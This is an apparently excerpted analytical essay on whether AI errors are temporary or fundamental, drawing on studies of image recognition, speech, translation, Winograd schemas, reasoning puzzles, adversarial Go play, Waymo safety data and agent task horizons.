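The total halves each time, so this method passes the smooth-returns test. But nearly all of the improvement comes from category A, which has few errors left. If each category falls by the same fraction as in the last step, the next tenfold increase leaves 0.4% in A and 3.1% in B. The total would then be about 3.4%, rather than the 2.5% expected from another halving. The separate counts therefore suggest a slowdown that isn't yet visible in the total.

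The rising share shows that B has been hard to remove with this method so far, but it doesn't show that the method can never remove it. B still fell by an eighth in the last step. At that rate, getting it below 1% would take ten more steps, or ten billion times the resources, which nobody will pay for. But the decline could speed up with better training data, for example, and some abilities of language models stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes before they appeared.

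### Mistakes in the answer key

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for over a decade to measure how well programs recognise what is in a picture. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large model made on some 20,000 of these photographs. A panel of five people reviewed each one, sometimes doing outside research. In one case they identified the city from a bridge in the background and confirmed that the yellow car in front was one of that city's taxis, as the model had said.

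The panel removed 298 of the 676 apparent errors (44%) because the model's answer was right or defensible, or because the official label was faulty. For instance, the model had called an unbaked bagel a bagel when the answer key had "dough".

An unaudited answer key can make a method fail the error-kind test even when the method lacks nothing. Suppose a better model halved the 378 genuine mistakes but still disagreed with the key on the other 298 pictures. Its apparent mistakes would fall from 676 to 487, and the share due to the key would rise from 44% to 61%, which would look just like category B.

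Vasudevan and colleagues sorted the genuine mistakes into four categories and then did the same for a stronger model, Greedy Soups. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Category | First model | Stronger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused two similar things, such as breeds of dog | 242 | 172 | −29% |
| Object not on the list of labels, so the model chose a similar one | 54 | 26 | −52% |
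| Misled by the surroundings | 52 | 32 | −38% |
| Unusual example of its class | 30 | 19 | −37% |
| All | 378 | 249 | −34% |

All four categories of error shrank, and their proportions changed no more than chance could explain. Image recognition therefore passes the procedure above. The evidence is limited, because it covers only two models, and the stronger model was not simply the first with more resources. The stronger model also made many mistakes on pictures that the first had got right.

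The panel also rated the severity of the mistakes and judged about 40% of the first model's to be "major", meaning that a person who knew the labels would find them obviously wrong. Yet on 1,000 photographs that human experts had also labelled, the model scored 97.8% and the best human 97.4%. A system can therefore score higher than people overall and still make mistakes that hardly any person would.

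Those mistakes might have been the kind that persists as models improve, so the panel collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. Most older models, which were much weaker overall, got between 10 and 25 of them right. The best recent model that had not been used to choose the photographs got 42 right. Obvious mistakes were also becoming less common, though Vasudevan and colleagues found no statistical evidence that they declined before the subtle ones.

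### Mistakes that people also make

Another way to check whether a method lacks something is to compare its mistakes with those of skilled people. If the mistakes are alike, they probably come from the difficulty of the material. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) made this comparison at Microsoft for telephone conversations, on which progress had seemed to stall in the 2000s. In calls between strangers, the recogniser got 5.8% of words wrong and professional transcribers got 5.9% wrong. In calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

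The machine and the transcribers tended to make more errors on the same speakers, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.73 for the two sets of calls. The words both most often got wrong were short ones such as "a", "it" and "is". The one clear difference was that the machine wrote "uhhuh" or something similar 74 times when the speaker had said "uh" or "um", a mistake the transcribers made only 9 times. A speaker says "uh" to keep the turn and "uhhuh" to let the other person go on, so people rarely confuse them. The machine processed each utterance separately and had no model of the dialogue. Stolcke and Droppo expected that adding one would help.

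They also ran a guessing game at a speech conference. Visitors saw a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance, with the errors marked, and guessed which was the human one. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly better than chance. The game is better evidence than the lists of frequent errors, because short words are so common in conversation that they would probably top any such list.

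But estimates of human error varied. IBM had several transcribers work on the same calls, with 12 to 18 rounds of listening in all, and got human error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%, the second for calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's machine made about 60% more errors than that on those calls, so the difficulty of the recordings can't account for all of its errors. IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation. Microsoft's transcribers and its machine worked from separate pieces, so both may have lacked context, which would make their mistakes look more alike than their abilities are.

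### What more data removed from translation

Neither study followed one method as its resources grew. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) came closer in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*. They wrote 108 short English sentences, each with one structure that is different in French, and asked three bilingual judges only whether that structure had been translated correctly.

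They compared an older phrase-based system, which joins up translations of stored phrases, with a small neural network trained on the same texts. They also tested Google's neural system, which had more layers and 100 to 1,000 times as much training text. The success rates were 31%, 53% and 68%. Some of the categories behaved very differently:

| Structure | Sentences | Phrase-based | Small neural network | Google |
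|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement across intervening words | 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositions left at the end | 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Common idioms | 6 | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Verbs that swap subject and object | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Verbs for a manner of movement | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To translate "the girl whom he was dancing with" into French, a system has to move "with" to the front of the clause. Linguists consider such links between distant words a classic difficulty. The small network failed on all six examples, but Google's larger system got all six right. Anyone who had tested only the small network would have put these examples in the resistant category.

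All three systems, even Google's, failed on four other categories of sentence. In one, the names must be exchanged, so "John misses Mary" should become "Mary manque à John". In another, "swam across the river" should become "crossed the river by swimming". The other two are general statements, such as "caviar is eaten with bread", and idioms with flexible wording. The four categories contain 12 sentences, which account for 16% of the phrase-based system's failures, 22% of the small network's and 33% of Google's if two of the three judges are enough to accept a translation.

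This is the same pattern as in the invented table, but in real data. However, a category that no system has solved necessarily makes up a larger share of the errors when the total number of errors falls, and these four categories have only two to four sentences each. The phrase-based system also uses a different method, so only the step from the small network to Google's counts as adding resources.

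Translation has improved a great deal since. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a yearly comparison of 60 systems. Professional annotators marked the errors for 15 language pairs, and in nine of them the human reference translation was not in the top-ranked group. Human judges were needed because the system that automatic scoring ranked first in all but one language pair did considerably worse when people judged it.

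Speech was the hardest material to translate, probably because the systems worked from faulty automatic transcripts. Literature was the easiest, but the organisers had picked the most difficult documents for news, speech and social media and not for literature, where the English text was two chapters of one amateur story. So the result doesn't show that literature is no longer hard to translate. In separate test suites, leading systems still had trouble with non-standard input, complex language, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

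*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives another example in which gender is the difficulty: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." A Czech translation has to mark the nurses as male or female, and the record shows that they are men. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both made them women. This is close to the problem Bar-Hillel had in mind, since a translator has to know who competes for a men's record.

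The benchmark has 3,456 such inputs in 109 languages. Contributors had to find inputs on which at least eight of ten machine translations failed, so the collection can't show how common these mistakes are in ordinary use. But each input comes with written rules that define a failure, which let researchers count which kinds remain in later models.

### Pronouns and common sense

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Both sentences have the same grammar, so a reader seems to need to know how objects fit into containers to tell what "it" means. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as a test of common sense. He named them Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example.

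The rules excluded pairs that word association could solve. For example, they ruled out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Examiners would use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing scores 50%. In most studies people score between 90% and 96%.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell what happened next. Several of them had helped to build the test. At its only competition, in 2016, six systems tried 60 similar pronoun problems and the best scored 58%. On the standard set of 273 sentences, scores then rose quickly:

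| System | Year | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program that searches for relevant knowledge | 2018 | 57.1% |
| Early language model built for the task | 2018 | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% |
| RoBERTa, with extra training on similar problems | 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, without extra training | 2020 | 88.3% |

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 gives the clearest comparison, because OpenAI used much the same method with a larger model and more text, and errors fell from 29.3% to 11.7%. In 2016 an observer would have had good reason to call these errors new in kind, since systems that learned from text were improving at translation while scores on pronoun problems stayed near chance. The observer would then have wrongly concluded that learning from text would fail.

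It would have been fairer for the symbolic approach. A reasoning program from 2019 solved 84.2% of the schemas when people prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand. When software processed the sentences, the program solved fewer than half. Its logic was adequate, but its builders had no automatic way to extract what it needed from ordinary English.

Kocijan and colleagues think the models passed the test by means other than common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a 2011 email, warning that engineers would find clever techniques for this one type of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Some evidence supports him. Association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, although the rules were meant to exclude such sentences. Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed the models' success to lax scoring,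 leftover clues and leakage from the training text, and scores dropped significantly when they altered the task to correct for these. Models that chose the right answer often couldn't pick out the right explanation for it.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A program that solved all 37 easy sentences and guessed the rest would score only 57%. Elazar's group tested models trained specifically on such problems, so their results don't extend to GPT-3. Leakage is harder to dismiss, because the schemas had been on the web for years when OpenAI collected GPT-3's training text.

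Even if Hofstadter was right about understanding, correcting the errors did not require anything that the method lacked. Calling them new in kind meant believing both that people resolve these pronouns by common sense and that nothing else would work. Only the first belief had much support. Kocijan and colleagues list the second among their own mistakes. Dreyfus had reasoned the same way about chess.

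They also conclude that whether the method succeeded depends on the goal. It succeeded if the goal was to resolve pronouns, but if the goal was common sense, the schemas were only a stand-in, and high scores on them are "not even guaranteed to be progress" on the larger problem. This resembles Bar-Hillel's warning. They suggest testing common sense with longer tasks and free-form answers, though they accept that these would be much harder to score.

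### Who draws the categories

The Winograd case can be scored as a pass or a fail, because "pronoun errors" had nearly disappeared by 2022 while "common-sense errors" had not. The main weakness of the error-kind test is that the observer chooses what counts as a kind, often after the result is known. In the invented table, an observer who never separates A from B sees a single category of error that halves at each step, and so passes the method.

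An observer who divides errors into small enough categories will find some that seem to resist improvement. Suppose there are 100 mistakes in 20 categories of five, and a better model has an even chance of fixing each mistake. Each category then has a 19% chance of keeping at least four of its five mistakes, so about four of the 20 will look resistant by luck alone. Most of the categories that Isabelle and colleagues used had between three and six sentences, so a single category whose score stays at zero is weak evidence that its errors are unusually hard to fix.

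They did at least fix their categories before seeing the translations. Vasudevan and colleagues formed theirs after reviewing many of the mistakes, and admit that some pictures fit more than one category. They checked the panel's classifications against WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree. When the right and wrong labels were next to each other in the tree, the panel had classified 81% of the errors as confusions between similar things, compared with 54% when the labels were further apart. The categories were therefore not arbitrary, but many borderline cases depended on judgement.

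Zouhar and colleagues defend starting from the failures, arguing that categories set in advance assume researchers already know what is difficult. That is a good reason to build categories from observed mistakes when the aim is to discover problems. But such categories can mislead forecasters. A category drawn around what today's best models get wrong contains only errors that have persisted so far, so it will make almost any method look as if it has stopped improving.

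The remedy is to keep the categories fixed and count how many of the next model's mistakes fall into each, using fresh examples. Vasudevan and colleagues did part of this when they applied the categories from their first model to Greedy Soups, and no category stood out as resistant to improvement.

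## Experiments that provoke errors

An ordinary test can reveal only the kinds of error that its questions provoke. If every question gives exactly the information needed to answer it, the scores can't show whether a system would ignore a detail that didn't matter. Researchers therefore alter a task in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone who has mastered it, and measure how far the score drops. In a well-known example from image recognition, a neural network that sorted photographs well could mislabel one after a change too slight for a person to notice.

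### Losing at Go

KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained to beat it. The attacking program steers the game towards a position in which KataGo has a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. This worked even when KataGo's search made 10 million visits to possible positions before each move. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

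KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), this made the attack less effective but didn't stop it. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developers added more positions, another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, which used 16 times as much search. People can easily play these positions correctly.

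These defeats don't count as a failure if the goal was to beat the best human players. AlphaGo met that goal in 2016, and anyone who now calls Go a failure because of the ring attack has changed the goal after seeing the result. The defeats would count against the more demanding goal of a program that no human can beat. They also show that a program's rating measures its strength against opponents who play in the usual way, so the rating can keep rising while a weakness like this remains.

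### School problems with altered details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to language models. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

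The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The drop for new names and numbers is the least convincing result, and GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models may have seen the original questions in training. They found the drop statistically significant for most models, but their test treated the score on the original questions as exact. A model that gets 87 out of 100 right might well have scored 80 or 93 on another hundred questions of the same kind. Other researchers proposed a test that allows for this variation, and Mirzadeh and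 colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their results are not significant under it.

The smaller models did much worse on problems with extra conditions. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained one of them, Phi-3.5, on problems with one extra condition. It became slightly better at those problems and worse at problems with two. They took this as a sign that more training data would not improve language models' reasoning. Yet in their own results, o1-preview did as well with two extra conditions as with none.

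The irrelevant clause caused the largest drops. Compared with the questions that had only new names and numbers, Gemma lost 57 percentage points, GPT-4o lost 32 and even o1-preview lost 15. School problems rarely mention anything that doesn't matter, so some pupils would probably subtract the small kiwis too. Part of the drop may reflect a reasonable guess about what the examiner wanted, but that doesn't explain every error. One question gave the prices Liam would pay "now" and mentioned that they had been 10% lower the year before, and o1-preview used the lower prices in its answer.

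Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Their results do show that these models handled the problems differently from someone who fully understood them. But a failure provoked in one system at one time can't show that the method is unable to remove it. To find that out, researchers have to repeat the test on later systems, as in the error-kind test. Here, the weakness with extra conditions disappeared in the best model, and the weakness with irrelevant clauses shrank.

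As with speech recognition, the verdict depends on how broadly we define the method. OpenAI had added reinforcement learning to o1-preview's training, so a critic could say that predicting text lacked something that reinforcement learning supplied. The critic would be only partly right, because GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, had already reached 88% with two extra conditions.

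### Errors that follow the probability of the answer

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) chose their alterations by considering how language models are trained. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, so they predicted that it would do better when the correct answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

One of the eleven tasks was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely messages and 13% of the unlikely ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was not.

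GPT-4 also did better when the task was more common. A shift of 13 letters appears on the internet over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when it was 12. The wrong answer is fluent English and is structured much like the correct one, as one would expect from a system that falls back on likely text when it can't carry out the procedure.

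People would probably also find a sensible message easier to decode, since context helps them catch mistakes. The results are still better evidence about the method than a collection of surprising failures, because McCoy and colleagues predicted the pattern from how models are trained and then tested for it.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests a year later in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). They found that the performance gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared in o1-preview. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. Part of the gap returned when they made the tasks harder. For instance, when sorting words that all began with "i", o1-preview did worse in reverse alphabetical order than in the usual order.

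The effect of likely answers persisted. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. One can compare its errors with GPT-4's:

| Messages | GPT-4's error rate | o1-preview's error rate | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 49% | 8% | 84% |
| Unlikely | 87% | 53% | 39% |

In a test with equal numbers of likely and unlikely messages, the unlikely ones would account for 64% of GPT-4's errors and 87% of o1-preview's. Under the error-kind test, this growing share suggests that unlikely answers are harder for this approach to fix, but o1-preview still decoded more than three times as many of them as GPT-4 did. McCoy and colleagues suggest another remedy, letting the model run a program. A program shifts letters correctly no matter how strange the message is, but the system is then no longer using the language model alone.

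### Puzzles that get longer

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length while the rules stay the same. Someone who has mastered the procedure can solve a larger stack by following it for longer.

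In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test models that reason at length before answering, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their scores fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near the size at which their scores collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well within their length limit. They did no better when the researchers gave them the full procedure. The researchers suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

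A sudden collapse doesn't require such a barrier. Small errors add up as they did in the ten-step example, and here each disk doubles the number of steps. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, regardless of the size of the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

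*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and treats an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual one as a sign of genuine reasoning. But under that formula, a model could follow the right procedure throughout, with a small, constant rate of slips, and still collapse abruptly.

However, a constant rate of slips doesn't fit all of Shojaee and colleagues' results. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40. A model that slips about once in 40 moves should solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. The models therefore seem to have made more mistakes per move on some larger puzzles, even though each move followed the same rules.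 DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the researchers made it choose the most probable token every time, so random word choice was not the main cause.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, attributes the collapses to the experiment's design. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most 12 or 13 disks. Some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen concedes that most collapses came well before the limit, but thinks the models chose to stop early. When he instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves, they did very well with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. He says he ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions.

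Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for such a familiar puzzle are probably in the training data, so producing one doesn't show that a model can carry out a long procedure. Their objection is fair, but the two experiments measure different abilities. Lawsen's result matters more to a customer who wants the puzzle solved, and the original result to someone who wants to know whether a model can keep track of a long sequence by itself.

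*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation about output limits by asking another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length can't fully explain the failures.

Lawsen's other objection was correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures. They removed these cases from a revised version of the paper and pointed out that most of the models' scores had already collapsed at three pairs,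 where the solution takes only 11 moves.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show the same failure. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat for four. Four or five pairs with a boat for three were much harder for it. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to the puzzle's difficulty, and a forecaster who took the earlier collapse as a limit on language models would have been wrong.

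The collapse on long puzzles has proved more persistent. Utsho and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and reported that accuracy still dropped abruptly beyond some level of difficulty, often by more than 50%. But any system that makes occasional mistakes will fail if the task is long enough, so it is more useful to ask whether newer models can solve longer puzzles than older ones before they fail.

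On a simpler task, the number of steps a model can complete varies widely between models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps models could carry out in one response when each step meant looking up a value and combining it with a running result. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 completed 2,176. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so if those ratios carried over, GPT-5's eighteenfold advantage over Gemini would let it solve puzzles with only about four more disks. A graph with the number of disks on the horizontal axis can therefore make large improvements look small.

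### Inconsistent and consistent errors

Developers can also avoid the collapse without a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system treats every move as a separate task and queries the model repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. It also discards responses that show signs of being unreliable.

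Voting is very effective against random slips. Suppose a model gives the right move 99% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, and its mistakes are independent. With one answer per move, the chance of a perfect solution is practically zero. If the system accepts a move only when it is three votes ahead, it makes about one mistake in the whole puzzle on average. With a lead of four, it has a 99% chance of making none. But on a move that the model usually gets wrong, voting makes the mistake more likely.

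It therefore matters whether a system's errors are consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two kinds with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to give a particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to give different answers to the same question. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose two models each get 20% of answers wrong on a test of yes-or-no questions. One always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, so its error-incoherence is zero. The other has an 80% chance of getting each question right. Its squared bias is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, so its error-incoherence is 80%. Taking the majority of eleven answers to each question would raise the second model's accuracy to about 99% but leave the first model's at 80%.

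The paper examines how the share of error that comes from variance changes as models become more capable and tasks more complex. It takes its name from the "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent systems act less as if they were pursuing a single goal. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. If the same is true of long practical tasks, many of the remaining failures will be slips that developers can reduce by having the model try again.

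A rising share of variance doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more erratic. If a model goes from always missing a yes-or-no question to getting it right half the time, it has improved, but its error-incoherence on that question rises from zero to 50%. Voting requires answers that a program can compare. This is easy for moves in a puzzle but harder for research plans, because two good plans may differ in every sentence.

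## Failure records of systems in use

A self-driving car that crashes on one trip in ten has a 90% chance of completing a one-trip demonstration without crashing. Whether people can rely on an AI system depends on failures too rare to appear in a single demonstration, or even in a test of a few hundred questions. Evidence about such failures comes from long use, and self-driving cars have the longest public record.

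### Self-driving cars

In 2004 DARPA offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered less than eight miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles, and in 2007 six completed a course through mock city streets among other moving cars. Google hired several engineers from these teams and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

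After such rapid progress, many people expected the rest to follow soon. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year, but none were running by then. Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. That was eight years after Brin's prediction, and the service covered only part of the Phoenix area.

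Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with a human benchmark built from police records for the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
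|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on very few events. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 gives a 95% confidence interval for the expected number from less than 1 to about 9, still far below 58.

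The injury figure depends partly on an estimate that human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for these. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure, but that its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

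Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average for human drivers includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a good reason to doubt that Waymo's software drives 82% more safely than an attentive person in a new car. The objection matters less to pedestrians, because the traffic they encounter includes old cars and distracted drivers.

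### Five tenfold steps

A car that fails seriously once in a thousand miles would impress almost any passenger. Fatal crashes in the United States happen roughly once in a hundred million miles of driving, which is five tenfold improvements away. Each improvement is harder than the last because the remaining failures come from rarer situations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten kinds of situation make the car fail and that each occurs once in 10,000 miles. Together they cause about one failure per thousand miles. Another ten kinds are each ten times rarer, the next ten are ten times rarer than those, and so on. Once developers have fixed the first ten, the car fails about once in 10,000 miles, mostly in situations that had caused few of the earlier failures. To reach one failure in a hundred million miles, developers have to fix situations that each occur only once in a hundred million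 miles, and they may not know about one until a car encounters it.

In this example the failure rate falls in proportion to the miles driven, so the method passes the smooth-returns test. Its exponent is also better than that of any scaling law for language models. But for most of that time nobody could safely remove the human driver, and newspapers would have reported one missed deadline after another.

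Waymo also accumulated driverless miles slowly at first. Its count starts in 2019 and did not reach one million until early 2023. Waymo now adds about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Simulation and test drives with a person at the wheel speed up the search for failures, but a simulator can only include situations someone has recorded or imagined.

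Systems in use can face odd situations, as an accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her underneath it as it tried to pull over, as a car normally should after a collision. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

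Waymo's cars may meet unfamiliar situations in each new city, but their injury rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, including Atlanta, where they have driven only 8.6 million miles. The overall reduction in injury crashes was 82% after about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same figure after 220 million. This is encouraging, but totals that include all earlier miles change slowly. If the injury rate had doubled in the latest quarter, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

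The types of crash that remain are harder to interpret. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, and these now make up almost half of its injury crashes. Many of them may not be errors by Waymo's software, because a car can do little about being hit from behind and the table doesn't show which vehicle ran into which. Front-to-rear crashes therefore may not be the resistant category they appear to be on the error-kind test.

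### Was the delay a false fail?

Anyone who decided in 2019 that self-driving cars would never carry the public was wrong, but it is less clear whether one of the three tests misled them. The false fail came mainly from treating missed deadlines as measurements. A missed deadline shows that the forecaster misjudged the pace, as Simon did with chess, but it isn't a fail on any of the tests. During the same years, California required companies to report how often a safety driver took over, and Waymo's figures improved a great deal. These figures were weak evidence, because companies had some freedom in what they counted and chose where to drive, but they correctly suggested that the technology was on a path to success.

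The sceptics had a better argument in rare events, which correctly predicted a long delay. It didn't show that the delay would be endless.

Ordinary people can now ride in Waymo's cars, which was Brin's goal, but Waymo hasn't reached the larger goal of a car that can drive wherever a person can. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers five areas that get hardly any snow. Waymo plans to start in Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, and Toronto's winters should test how well its cars drive in snow.

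Waymo's mileage is also small, at 50 million miles a quarter, or about one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive themselves. According to Clubic, Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers, one fatal crash per hundred million miles, would have a 7% chance of driving 271 million miles without one. So even if Waymo had had no fatal crashes so far, there would be some doubt about whether its rate is lower than that of human drivers.

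### Constant risk in software agents

Software agents are language models that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps. Their record is much shorter, and researchers measure it in task length instead of miles. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a skilled person would need. The chance of success then falls exponentially:

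chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% task horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. Tasks made of many steps, like the ten-step example, follow this pattern if the agent is unlikely to recover from a mistake.

The model predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed more often. For an 80% chance of success, the task length is t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32 of the 50% horizon h. For a 99% chance, it is about one seventieth of h.

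The half-life model also gives a rough idea of how long it takes AI to become reliable. On short tasks, making failures ten times rarer requires a half-life ten times as long, which is 3.3 doublings. Ord used the seven-month doubling time from METR's original study and concluded that each tenfold reduction in failures takes about two years. Five such reductions would take about ten years, or about five years with the 3.5-month doubling time from one later estimate. These figures assume that the trend continues and that the risk of failure is constant throughout a task.

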